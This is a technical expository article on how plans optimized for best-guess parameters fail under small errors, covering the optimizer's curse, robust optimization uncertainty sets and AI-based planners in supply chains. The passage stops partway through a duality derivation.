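# Nominal optimization and brittleness in deployed AI decision systems

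## What a nominal plan is and how it can fail

Nominal optimization is the practice of computing the best plan for one assumed set of numbers, such as next month's demand, the driving time between two depots or the yield of a machine, and then carrying out that plan as though the numbers were exact. Planning software in logistics, production, scheduling and energy routinely works this way. The numbers are never quite right. Often the error does little harm, but in some problems an error of one or two percent makes the plan impossible to carry out or removes much of the profit that justified it. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning decisions, have worked on uncertain data since the 1950s. The problem now affects AI too, because AI systems forecast demand, write planning models and in some designs place the orders themselves.

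### Variables, constraints and best guesses

An optimization problem has decision variables, which are the quantities a planner can set, such as how many packs to make or which truck visits which customer. An objective is a formula that scores any choice of those quantities, usually as a cost or a profit. Constraints are the conditions a plan has to meet, like the hours in a working week or the floor space in a warehouse. A plan that meets all of them is feasible, and the feasible plan with the best score is optimal.

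Solvers, the programs that search for optimal plans, cope with very large problems when every formula is linear, so that doubling a quantity doubles its effect. The compact way to write such a linear program is

minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b,

where x lists the decisions, c the cost of one unit of each, b the available amount of each resource, and A how much of each resource one unit of each decision uses up. If some decisions must be whole numbers (a generator is either on or off), the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program.

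A constraint's slack is the gap between what it allows and what the plan uses. A constraint with no slack is binding. The optimal plan of a linear program practically always has at least one binding constraint, since otherwise the planner could adjust the plan slightly and earn more. Slack absorbs errors, but optimization removes it wherever it costs money.

The entries of c, A and b are the parameters. Nominal parameters are the single best-guess values that the model treats as exact, and the nominal plan is the plan that is optimal if they are exact. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski trace the errors in these values to several sources. Future demand is unknown when the solver runs, so the model uses a forecast. Engineers can measure the properties of machines and materials only approximately, and the true values drift. Even if the model is perfect, a factory cannot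 set a valve or a dose as precisely as the solver computes it. Delivering 1 percent more of a quantity than the plan specifies has the same effect on the constraints as if every coefficient attached to that quantity had been 1 percent off.

The nominal value is usually an average. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski observe in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that many models ignore uncertainty altogether and use a representative figure such as the expected value. Students learn this habit early. Borchers (2009) remarked in a review of *Robust Optimization* that introductory textbooks typically assume precise data.

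A perturbation is a difference between a parameter's nominal value and its real value. For example, a batch of raw material is slightly weak, or a truck trip modeled as 30 minutes takes 34. The underlying process has not changed, so records of past batches or trips give a fair idea of how large the errors tend to be, and a planner can use them to size a safety margin. Distribution shift is a change in the process itself, such as when the supplier moves to a different source, or a competitor closes and demand jumps. The old records are then no longer a reliable guide, and a margin based on them may be the wrong size.

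### The two-drug example

A small production problem shows the mechanism with numbers a reader can check by hand. It opens the first chapter of the book by Ben-Tal and colleagues and also appears in MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, a section of a solver manual that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski co-wrote.

A company makes two drugs, DrugI and DrugII, from an active agent that it extracts from two raw materials, RawI and RawII. A thousand packs of DrugI sell for $6,200, contain 0.5 grams of the agent and cost $700 to produce, not counting raw material. The figures for DrugII are $6,900, 0.6 grams and $800. RawI costs $100 a kilogram and contains 0.01 grams of agent per kilogram; RawII costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 grams. The decision variables are the kilograms of each material to buy and the packs of each drug to make, in thousands. The objective is sales income minus all costs.

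The solver's answer is to buy 438.8 kilograms of RawII and no RawI, and to make 17,552 packs of DrugI and no DrugII. The predicted profit is $8,820, or 8.8 percent of the $100,000 budget.

| Constraint | Condition | Nominal plan uses | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active agent | 0.01 RawI + 0.02 RawII ≥ 0.5 DrugI + 0.6 DrugII | all 8.78 g | 0 |
| Budget | 100 RawI + 199.90 RawII + 700 DrugI + 800 DrugII ≤ 100,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
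| Storage | RawI + RawII ≤ 1,000 | 439 kg | 561 kg |
| Labour | 90 DrugI + 100 DrugII ≤ 2,000 | 1,580 hours | 420 hours |
| Equipment | 40 DrugI + 50 DrugII ≤ 800 | 702 hours | 98 hours |

The budget and agent constraints are binding. The other three have slack, and the company could underestimate its equipment hours by 10 percent without having to change anything.

Agent content is another matter. Ben-Tal and colleagues suppose that the content of RawI varies by 0.5 percent around its nominal value and that of RawII by 2 percent, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each sits at one end of its range or the other with equal probability. A kilogram of RawII then contains either 0.0204 or 0.0196 grams. In the weak case the company cannot make 17,552 packs. It makes 17,201, and MOSEK puts the resulting profit at $6,929, which is 21 percent below the prediction. (Reworking the sum from the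 data gives a figure nearer $6,890; nothing in the argument turns on the difference.)

A 2 percent error cuts profit by more than 20 percent because the margin is thin. Sales income is about $109,000, so a 2 percent drop loses roughly $2,200. The company has already paid for the raw material, so it saves only about $250 in operating costs on the packs it does not make. The rest of the loss comes out of a profit of less than $9,000.

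A strong batch does not make up for a weak one, either. At 0.0204 grams, some agent is left over, but the company has no money left to turn it into drugs, so it earns the same $8,820 as before. The average profit over the two cases is about 11 percent below the prediction, even though the estimate of 0.02 grams was exactly right on average.

Ben-Tal and colleagues then solve the problem's robust counterpart, where the only change is that the agent constraint must hold even at the lowest content of each material, 0.00995 grams for RawI and 0.0196 for RawII. The company now buys 877.7 kilograms of RawI and no RawII, makes 17,467 packs of DrugI, and earns $8,295 whatever the content within those ranges. That is about 6 percent less than the nominal plan's predicted profit, but the nominal plan's average profit is about 5 percent below $8,295.

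The comparison of averages assumes that content always sits at an extreme. If it varied evenly across the whole range, the nominal plan would average about $8,340, slightly better than the robust plan, but the robust plan would still guarantee at least $8,295.

The reversal in purchasing stems from a difference of five dollars per gram of agent. At nominal values, a gram costs $9,995 from RawII and $10,000 from RawI. To save that 0.05 percent, the nominal plan uses only RawII, whose agent content is four times as variable.

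### Infeasible, disappointing or unstable

The most drastic failure is infeasibility, where the real numbers violate a constraint and nobody can carry out the plan as written. The drug company could solve this by making fewer packs, but Ben-Tal and colleagues warn that in general no such small repair is evident, and that some plans need complete reshaping. How serious a violation is depends largely on whether the constraint is hard. A late delivery may only incur a penalty, but in an example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, a chemical plant cannot recombine more of a component than an earlier stage of the process has separated out. *Position Paper* (Hu, 2026), which calls for solvers to attach a robustness report to every plan, notes that a modest cut in capacity may make an optimal delivery route infeasible.

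Other plans remain workable but deliver less than predicted. The drop from $8,820 to $6,929, after the company trims production to fit the agent it has, is a shortfall of this kind. Shortfalls also occur when no constraint is at risk of being violated. Prices or costs may turn out worse than their nominal values. And when a planner picks the option with the best estimate, the result tends to fall short of that estimate even if the estimates are unbiased, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

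Other plans change sharply when the inputs barely change. Suppose a laboratory revises the content of RawII from 0.02 grams to slightly below 0.01999 grams. The optimal purchase switches from 439 kilograms of RawII to about 877 kilograms of RawI, while the predicted profit changes by about half a percent. Whole-number decisions make such jumps more likely because they can't change gradually. A generator, for example, is either on or off. Hu describes power schedules that remain feasible after a small forecast error but call for quite a different set of units to run.

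Production planners have long called this nervousness. Their software typically replans every period with new data, and whenever demand differs from the forecast, the size or timing of later orders may change. *Less Nervous MRP Systems* reports that factories had made little use of the Wagner-Whitin method, a technique for deciding when and how much to produce, and that a frequently quoted reason was its extreme sensitivity to demand estimates. The paper proposes adding the cost of schedule changes to the objective, so that the schedule changes only when the savings exceed that cost. Inderfurth (2024), in *Analytical Planning Stability Research*, treats stability as a third criterion alongside cost and service, partly because companies find it very hard to express nervousness in money.

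Whether a swing does harm depends on who has to adjust to it. The drug company can switch suppliers at almost no cost before it signs a contract. But changing a weekly railway timetable can cause incidents even when the new plan scores well on its objective. *A solution robustness approach applied to network optimization problems* (2021) points out that passengers used to the old timetable may miss a train that now leaves earlier, and that an operator may throw a switch out of habit when the new plan no longer needs it.

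### Where AI enters

AI decision systems fall into two types, depending on what sets the final numbers. In one type, the AI makes forecasts or writes the optimization model, and a solver makes the plan. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), describes systems in which a language model turns a problem stated in ordinary prose into a formal program and passes it to a solver. The AI can also finish its work before the system starts operating. In *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model read product descriptions such as "winter coat" from the Chinese retailer JD.com and drew a 52-week seasonal demand curve for each item. Statistical forecasting and an optimization routine then set every order without calling the language model again.

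In the other type, the AI chooses the actions itself. It may be a learned policy, usually a neural network trained in simulation to map the current situation directly to an action. It may also be a language-model agent that reads stock levels and recent sales and outputs an order quantity, as in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), where general-purpose models run supply-chain ordering without special training. Commercial software is moving in this direction. Wilson (2026) reported in *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* that the planning vendor Blue Yonder was replacing dashboards with supervised agents.

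Mixed designs are common. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares a conventional ordering rule and a language model, each working alone, with two combinations. In one, the language model receives the rule's recommendation and may override it, so the system belongs with those in which the AI chooses actions. In the other, the language model only estimates the inputs and the rule sets the order, so the system belongs with those in which the AI supplies a model. An AI that writes a reusable planning program but plays no part in running it is harder to place. Peran and colleagues cite an example, a job-scheduling heuristic that Google's AlphaEvolve discovered and that Google runs on its computing clusters.

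A nominal plan, in the strict sense, exists only where there is an explicit model. If a solver makes the plan, anyone can list the model's parameters, change them and see when the plan fails. If a language model writes the program for the solver, it may also leave out a constraint. The code then runs without errors but solves the wrong problem, and varying the coefficients that are present may never reveal the omission. An agent that names an order quantity directly may have no list of nominal parameters. Its order can still rest on a fixed guess about demand that nobody wrote down, but establishing that requires experiments on the agents because mathematics about linear programs cannot show it.

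### Proofs, benchmarks, experiments and field records

A proof holds for every problem that meets its assumptions, but it does not show whether a particular warehouse meets them. In research on nervousness, the formulas that Inderfurth reviews establish general relations between an ordering rule and the stability of its plans, mainly for a single product at a single stage with stable average demand. Simulations can handle many products and stages, but their findings are specific to the set-up simulated.

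Numerical studies measure how badly nominal plans fail on standard problems. Researchers solve a published problem at its nominal values, perturb the parameters and record the damage. The results depend on which problems they choose and how they perturb the parameters. Hu notes that sampling random perturbations gives an estimated failure rate with few guarantees. Searching for the worst perturbation can find a specific case in which the plan fails, but it doesn't show how likely that case is.

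Experiments with AI planners can hold a task fixed and change only the planner, or only the conditions, to identify what caused a difference in results. But the tasks are artificial. In InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 stocking problems on which Liu and colleagues tested their system, there is no fee for placing an order, and the planner receives full demand data even when the shelf was empty, whereas a real shop can record only what it sold. Many benchmarks for model-writing also contain wrong reference answers, so a high score may partly reflect errors in the answer key.

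Records of deployed systems are the only evidence from conditions that no researcher designed, including distribution shift. But a company runs one plan at a time, so what the alternative would have earned is usually unknown. Companies also decide what to publish. Peran and colleagues point out that outside researchers cannot check AlphaEvolve's results in production because the infrastructure behind them is proprietary.

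## Proofs that optimizing magnifies errors in the model

The drug company's plan failed because it used all the active agent that the model predicted would be available. Linear programs routinely produce plans that sit at their limits, and a short calculation shows how often small errors then make those plans fail.

### Why a plan with no slack fails so often

If fewer than n constraints bind in a feasible plan for a linear program with n decision variables, the planner can shift the plan forwards or backwards along some line without disturbing the binding constraints. Because the objective is linear, if shifting one way lowers the profit, shifting the other way raises it. The planner can therefore move in a direction that doesn't lower the profit until another constraint binds, and repeat this until n constraints bind, which puts the plan at a corner of the feasible region. So if a linear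 program with non-negative quantities has an optimal plan, it has one at a corner.

The drug problem has four variables, and four constraints bind: the budget, the agent, and the requirements that RawI and DrugII not be negative. The last two involve no data, so data errors can't make the plan violate them. More generally, a corner plan with m quantities above zero has at least m binding constraints besides the nonnegativity requirements, such as resource limits. A plan with hundreds of quantities above zero therefore has hundreds of these other constraints with no slack.

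Suppose that k of the binding constraints contain uncertain coefficients. Constraint i reads aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ, and the nominal plan x* meets it with exact equality. If the real coefficients are aᵢ + dᵢ, the plan uses dᵢᵀx* more than the nominal amount, so it violates the constraint exactly when dᵢᵀx* is positive. If that quantity is symmetric around zero and never exactly zero, the chance of a violation is one half. If the errors in different constraints are also independent, all k constraints hold with probability (1/2)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one fails is

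1 − 2^(−k).

For k = 1 this is 50 percent, as in MOSEK's drug example, where a weak batch is as likely as a strong one. For k = 5 it is 97 percent, and for k = 10 it is 99.9 percent.

The formula does not include the size of the errors, so errors of a hundredth of a percent break the plan as often as errors of 10 percent. For the same reason, the result does not measure how large the violation is, and a missing milligram counts as a failure just as a missing truck does. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski measured the size of the violations on NETLIB, a public library of linear programs.

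Independence is the most doubtful of the assumptions. If a single cause, such as heavy traffic, tightens every constraint at once, they all hold or all fail together, and the chance of failure is one half for any k. No form of dependence can make it lower, because the chance that at least one constraint fails is never less than the chance that a particular one does. The formula also assumes symmetry, which fails when a planner enters a cautious figure for capacity. That builds in slack and lowers the risk per constraint below one half. Finally, the formula assumes that the company carries out the plan as written.

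A little slack makes failure much less likely. If errors are normally distributed and there are ten independent constraints, the chance that at least one fails is 99.9 percent with no slack. When each constraint has slack equal to two standard deviations of its error, each fails with probability 2.3 percent, and the chance that at least one fails drops to about 21 percent. With three standard deviations, that chance is about 1.3 percent.

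### The optimizer's curse

Errors in the objective cannot make a plan infeasible, but they distort what the planner expects to gain from it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the resulting disappointment and gave a short proof that it occurs.

Let option i have true value μᵢ and estimate Vᵢ, where each estimate is right on average. Let s be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Two facts hold by definition: Vₛ ≥ V_b, because the planner chose s, and μ_b ≥ μₛ. Together they give

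Vₛ − μₛ ≥ V_b − μₛ ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left side is how much the chosen option's estimate overstates its value. The right side averages zero, because b is a fixed option and its estimate is unbiased. So the average overstatement is at least zero, and it is positive if there is any chance that another option outscores the best one. The proof doesn't assume that the estimates are normally distributed or independent.

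The size of the overstatement does depend on such details. In Smith and Winkler's benchmark case, all n options have the same true value, and the estimates have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. The chosen estimate is then the largest of n random draws.

| Number of equally good options | Expected overstatement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
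| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The figure grows slowly and is still a little under five with a million options. But a solver may choose among far more plans than that, and it searches them all for the highest score.

Similar plans share most of their errors, which limits the effect. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the planner picks that one. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, the chance is 50 percent and the average overstatement is zero. For normal errors that all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the figures in the table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them.

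The optimizer's curse is also weaker when one option is clearly better than the others, though the reduction is smaller than the original article reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces a column of results affected by a mistake in the simulation. The column covers three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the gap between neighbours is one standard deviation of the estimates, the planner picks the best option 73 percent of the time, and the expected overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the original article. When the gap is two standard deviations, the overstatement is 0.21, compared with 0.05 in the original. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the original column without the correction.

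A good decision can still have a disappointing result. When all the options are equally good, the overstatement is largest, yet no choice is worse than another. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, a blog discussion from July, points out that the optimizer may well be choosing correctly and that the error is in the estimate of the total value. The example comes from *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2007). Each of many school districts adopts whichever of two teaching methods scored better in a local trial, and someone then averages the winning scores to predict the national result. Averaging over more districts does not help, because the winning score is too high on average in every one of them. A company makes the same mistake when it lets each of its warehouses pick the better-looking of two delivery schedules and adds up the projected savings.

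### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the planner knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of options of this kind are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error of the estimate has standard deviation σ. The adjusted estimate is

αV + (1 − α)m, where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

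The noisier the estimate, the closer α is to zero and the further the result moves toward m. If every estimate is equally noisy, the adjustment lowers the predicted gain but doesn't change the ranking, which fits Gelman's point. If the noise differs, the ranking can change. Suppose new routing plans save $10,000 a week on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000. Plan A has an estimated saving of $15,000 with an error of $2,000, and plan B has one of $20,000 with an error of $8,000. For plan A, α is 0.8 and the adjusted estimate is $14,000. For plan B, α is 0.2 and the adjusted estimate is $12,000. Choosing plan B for its higher raw estimate would have been the worse decision, and the forecast would have been too optimistic.

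This adjustment makes the expected disappointment zero. The adjusted estimate is the average true value given everything the planner has measured, and the planner chooses using only those measurements, so choosing introduces no bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves this and shows that choosing by adjusted estimates yields at least as much true value on average as choosing by raw ones.

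This works only if m and τ are right. If the planner assumes that true values vary far more than they do, α is close to one and most of the curse remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that planners usually err in this direction, because people who know little tend to assume a wide spread. Rogard and colleagues instead estimate the spread from the options themselves. For companies that run thousands of online experiments, Mudd and four co-authors (2025) propose a shrinkage factor specific to each experiment, which makes the result less sensitive to the assumed prior.

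Another remedy is to choose a decision using one set of data and estimate its gain using a second, independent set. This works if the second set of estimates is unbiased, but estimates from predictive models often aren't. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulation of matching refugees to cities to increase employment, set up so that no policy could do better than random assignment. A standard evaluation, in which a model predicts the outcomes of placements that never happened, still reported employment gains of around 60 percent. Splitting the data does not solve this in general, because two models trained on separate halves can share the same systematic error, for instance where both have little data and their predictions are pulled toward the average. The optimizer then favours decisions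 that the first model overestimates, and the second model overestimates them too.

Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 articles in the journal Management Science that reported gains from data-driven policies relied on this kind of evaluation. The gains may still be real. The team behind one of the refugee-matching systems responded to the critique with estimates that do not depend on a predictive model, and these established an improvement.

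The size of the bias also varies widely. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation* (2026) measured it for policies that pick a fixed number of people to treat, when the same data is used to choose and evaluate them. The estimated value was 23.6 percent too high on a synthetic dataset and 6.9 percent too high on the IHDP dataset, but slightly too low on two others.

### Plans computed from a sample of scenarios

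Using many scenarios instead of one best guess reduces the problem without removing it. In sample average approximation, the planner draws N scenarios of demand or travel times, and the solver finds the plan with the lowest average cost over them. Let f(x) be the true expected cost of plan x, f_N(x) its average cost in the sample, and v the lowest true expected cost that any plan achieves. For any plan fixed in advance, f_N(x) is an unbiased estimate of f(x). The lowest sample cost, however, is by definition no higher than f_N(x) for every x. Taking averages on both sides gives

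E[min f_N] ≤ f(x) for every x, and therefore E[min f_N] ≤ v.

So the predicted cost is too low on average, even compared with the true cost of the best plan that exists. Shapiro's *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming* (2003) describes how fast the gap between the two shrinks as the number of scenarios, N, grows. When several plans tie for best, the gap multiplied by √N approaches the expected maximum of a set of normal variables, one for each tied plan. This is the optimizer's curse again. With ten tied plans, independent errors and a cost whose standard deviation across scenarios is σ, the gap is about 1.54σ/√N, so halving it takes four times as many scenarios. When a single plan is best, the gap shrinks faster than 1/√N, but it can still be large if many other plans come close.

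The plan's true cost lies above v because the solver has fitted the plan to the sample. The total shortfall therefore has two parts. *The Optimizer's Windfall* (2026) states in general form that the optimism of a sampled optimum equals the bias in the optimal value plus the expected regret, which is the extra cost of not having the truly best plan. None of this requires a linear model or a solver. A year of weekly sales records is a sample with N = 52, and a neural-network policy that minimizes average cost over a fixed set of simulated weeks has the same bias to the extent that training finds the minimum.

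### What it costs to ignore uncertainty

Stochastic programming, the branch of optimization that works with probability distributions instead of single values, has two standard measures of what uncertainty costs. They compare three quantities:

- C_nominal is the expected cost of carrying out the nominal plan when the parameters actually vary.
- C_stochastic is the lowest expected cost of any plan that the planner has to fix before the parameters are known.
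- C_informed is the expected cost if the planner could learn the parameters first and then plan.

The value of the stochastic solution, C_nominal − C_stochastic, is what the planner loses by treating best guesses as exact. The expected value of perfect information is C_stochastic − C_informed, which *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) describes as an upper bound on what a survey or other investigation is worth. Neither value can be negative, because the nominal plan is one of the plans the stochastic program considers, and a planner who knows the parameters could still use the stochastic program's plan.

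The value of the stochastic solution can be small. In one textbook problem, a farmer divides land among crops when yields are equally likely to be 20 percent below average, average or 20 percent above. According to *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions*, the best fixed plan earns $108,390 on average and the nominal plan earns $107,240, so the value of the stochastic solution is $1,150, about 1 percent. Perfect information would be worth about $7,016, so a better forecast could help this farmer far more than a better planning method.

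The newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who orders copies before knowing the day's demand, can give a very different result. Let demand be normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Each unit short costs 9 in lost profit and goodwill, and each unit left over costs 1. The nominal model fixes demand at 100, so the nominal plan is to order 100, with a predicted cost of zero.

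To find the best order, consider adding one more unit. It saves 9 if demand exceeds the order and costs 1 otherwise. The planner should keep adding units until the two balance, which happens when

P(demand ≤ order) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

For this distribution, the order that minimizes average cost is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, or 125.6 units. Its average cost is (9 + 1) × 20 × φ(1.28), or about 35.1, where φ is the standard normal density. An order of 100 units has an average cost of (9 + 1) × 20 × φ(0), or about 79.8.

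| Order | Average units short | Average units left over | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0 (nominal plan) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 79.8 |
| 112.8 | 3.2 | 16.0 | 44.4 |
| 125.6 (best order) | 0.9 | 26.6 | 35.1 |

The value of the stochastic solution is 44.7, more than the best plan's total cost of 35.1. With perfect information the seller would order exactly what customers want and have no cost, so perfect information is worth 35.1. The forecast of 100 was correct on average, and the loss of 44.7 comes entirely from planning as though demand were certain to be 100. Shapiro explains the overoptimistic prediction with Jensen's inequality. If the cost curves upward as the data move away from their average, the cost at the average is lower than the average cost.

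The middle row of the table shows the order of a seller who believes the standard deviation is 10 when it is really 20. Even this rough allowance for uncertainty achieves about four fifths of the possible saving. A seller who simply orders last week's demand, which is sample average approximation with N = 1, does much worse. The predicted cost is again zero, but the real average cost is about 113.

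These figures hold only if the demand distribution is correct. If demand has shifted to a mean of 140 and nobody has noticed, the order of 125.6 costs about 157 on average. The value of the stochastic solution is computed from old data, so it does not reflect the shift.

### When the nominal plan is good enough

If a shortage and a surplus cost the same, say 5 each, the balancing condition becomes P(demand ≤ order) = 0.5, so the best order is the median demand. For a symmetric distribution the median equals the mean, so the nominal plan is optimal, but its predicted cost is zero while the real average is 79.8. If demand is skewed, the median and the mean differ, and the nominal plan is not optimal even at equal costs.

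Ample slack also makes nominal values safe to use, as with the drug company's equipment hours.

Recourse, the ability to change decisions after some of the uncertainty has resolved, can have the same effect. Suppose a neighbouring shop will supply the newsvendor's missing units at an extra cost of 1 each. The shortage cost falls from 9 to 1, ordering the mean becomes optimal, and the average cost drops to about 16. Frequent replanning protects a nominal planner in the same way, provided that late changes cost little and early decisions haven't ruled out the good ones.

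The best-known case in which nominal planning is exactly optimal comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as an aircraft with repeated small corrections. Let x be the system's current deviation from its target, u the correction and w a random disturbance that averages zero. The next deviation is ax + bu + w, and the controller has to minimize the average of its square plus a charge ru² for effort. Expanding the square gives

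(ax + bu)² + ru² + variance of w.

The disturbance adds a constant that does not depend on u, so the best correction is the same as it would be without the disturbance. With many steps, the same argument applies to each step, working backwards from the last, because the lowest achievable cost at each step is again a quadratic function of the deviation plus a constant. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. It still holds when the sensors are noisy, as long as the noise is Gaussian. The controller then computes its best estimate of x and treats the estimate as exact. Bernhardsson and Åström describe the resulting design, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, as linear feedback combined with state estimation in *Control System Design*. Engineers used it for aircraft and the space program, where good models were often available.

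The proof covers errors in w but not in a and b, the coefficients of the model. Even so, a controller that can measure x directly has a guaranteed gain margin, which is the range by which the real strength of its corrections can differ from the modelled strength before the system becomes unstable. Bernhardsson and Åström give this range as anything from half the modelled strength upwards. Whether LQG controllers had a similar guarantee remained an open question until 1978, when *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that they do not.

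The proof is a counterexample with only two state variables. Doyle's controller depends on two numbers, q for how heavily the design penalizes deviations and s for how strong the disturbances are. Define f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + s). If the real system responds to corrections m times as strongly as the model assumes, then stability requires, among other conditions,

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0, which means m < 1 + 1/(d·f).

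With q = s = 60, both f and d equal 10, and a response just over 1 percent stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. With q = s = 9,600, the limit falls to 0.01 percent. A second condition limits m from below in a similar way. The controller is exactly optimal for its model in each case. It is fragile because of the estimator, which predicts the system's movements from the nominal response and so predicts them wrongly when the real response differs.

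The margins shrink as the penalty on deviations grows relative to the penalty on effort, or as the assumed disturbances get stronger. Doyle remarked that engineers had often regarded these adjustments as ways to make a design less sensitive. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that LQG controllers are usually fragile, and many have comfortable margins. Doyle advised designers to test the margins of each design.

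## What robust optimization guarantees and what it assumes

The drug company protected its plan by requiring the agent constraint to hold even at the lowest content of each material. Robust optimization extends this step to uncertain problems in general. The planner chooses an uncertainty set U, which is the set of parameter values against which the plan must hold. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, assume only that the real data lie somewhere in U. Each value in U defines an ordinary optimization problem, so Ben-Tal and colleagues describe an uncertain problem as a family of ordinary ones. The robust counterpart is the problem of finding the best plan that is feasible for the whole family:

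minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b for every (A, b) in U.

If the costs c are also uncertain, the planner can add a variable t and minimize it subject to cᵀx ≤ t for every c in the set, as in the general form given in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's (2006) overview. The plan's cost will not exceed the resulting t as long as the data stay in U.

Robust optimization guarantees, without using probabilities, that a plan is feasible if the real data lie in the uncertainty set U. If the data lie outside U, the plan may be infeasible. Finding such a plan is computationally difficult because a set with infinitely many values produces infinitely many constraints. Much of the theory is about replacing these with a few equivalent constraints.

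### One constraint and three uncertainty sets

Suppose a depot has b minutes of driving time available and plans 100 trips. The constraint is

Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, with aⱼ = āⱼ + dⱼzⱼ,

where xⱼ is how often the depot makes trip j, āⱼ is the trip's nominal length, dⱼ is its largest possible deviation, and zⱼ is an error between −1 and 1. A robust plan has to satisfy

Σ āⱼxⱼ + (largest value of Σ dⱼxⱼzⱼ over the allowed errors) ≤ b.

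The term in brackets is the safety margin, the only part that depends on the uncertainty set. Suppose each trip nominally takes 30 minutes, give or take 6, and the depot makes each trip once. The nominal total is 50 hours.

The simplest set is the box, which allows each error to take any value between −1 and 1, whatever the others are. In the worst case, every trip runs 6 minutes late, so the margin is Σ dⱼxⱼ = 600 minutes, or ten hours. Allen Soyster proposed this kind of model in 1973. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) reports that researchers then neglected it until the late 1990s. The box gives complete protection as long as no trip deviates by more than 6 minutes. But if the errors are independent, all 100 trips will practically never run 6 minutes late on the same day.

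Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoid instead limits the combined size of the errors by requiring Σ zⱼ² ≤ Ω². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the margin, Ω√(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²), which is 60Ω minutes here. If the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and at most 1 in absolute value, the probability of violating the constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2).

The proof is short. Write wⱼ for dⱼxⱼ and W for √(Σ wⱼ²). For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

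P(Σ wⱼzⱼ > ΩW) ≤ exp(−λΩW) × E[exp(λ Σ wⱼzⱼ)].

Because the errors are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of one factor per trip. Each factor is at most exp(λ²wⱼ²/2) for a symmetric error between −1 and 1. The right side is therefore at most exp(−λΩW + λ²W²/2), and choosing λ = Ω/W makes this bound equal to exp(−Ω²/2).

Limiting the chance of a violation to 1 percent requires Ω = 3.03, which gives a margin of 182 minutes. This is about three hours, compared with ten for the box, because late and early trips partly cancel, so the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of trips.

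The 1 percent limits the chance that the plan violates the constraint, not the chance that the data fall outside the ellipsoid. Suppose every trip is exactly 6 minutes early or 6 minutes late. Then Σ zⱼ² is always 100, and the ellipsoid contains only points where it is at most Ω², which is 9.2, so the data are never in the ellipsoid. The plan still works on at least 99 percent of days, because most points outside the ellipsoid don't violate this constraint.

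Earlier robust plans risked being too conservative, so Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, wanted a method that let the planner adjust how conservative the plan is. They introduced the budget of uncertainty, Γ, which limits how many parameters take their worst values at once. Each error zⱼ is still between −1 and 1, and Σ |zⱼ| ≤ Γ. In the worst case, the Γ trips with the largest dⱼxⱼ run as late as possible and the rest take their nominal time. If Γ is 24.3, 24 trips are fully late and one more has 0.3 of its maximum delay. Under the same assumptions about the errors, the chance of a violation is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)), where n is the number of uncertain coefficients.

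| Uncertainty set | Margin in minutes | Driving time to reserve | Bound on chance of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 600 | 60.0 hours | 0 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 3.03 | 182 | 53.0 hours | 1% |
| Budget, Γ = 30.3 | 182 | 53.0 hours | 1% |
| Budget, Γ = 24.3 (tighter bound) | 146 | 52.4 hours | 1% |

The ellipsoid and the budget give the same margin because all the trips have the same possible deviation. In practice, the budget keeps the constraint linear, while the ellipsoid's square root makes it nonlinear, which is harder to handle when some decisions must be whole numbers.

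### Deriving the budget version

For a fixed plan, let uⱼ = dⱼxⱼ be the most that trip j can add to the total. (If xⱼ can be negative, use its absolute value.) Only errors that lengthen the total matter in the worst case, so the margin is the answer to a small linear program:

maximize Σ uⱼzⱼ subject to Σ zⱼ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1.

As it stands, this puts a maximization inside a constraint, which a solver for linear programs can't accept. Linear programming duality turns it into a minimization. Attach a price p ≥ 0 to the budget limit and a price qⱼ ≥ 0 to each limit zⱼ ≤ 1, and choose them so that p + qⱼ ≥ uⱼ for every trip. Then for any allowed errors,

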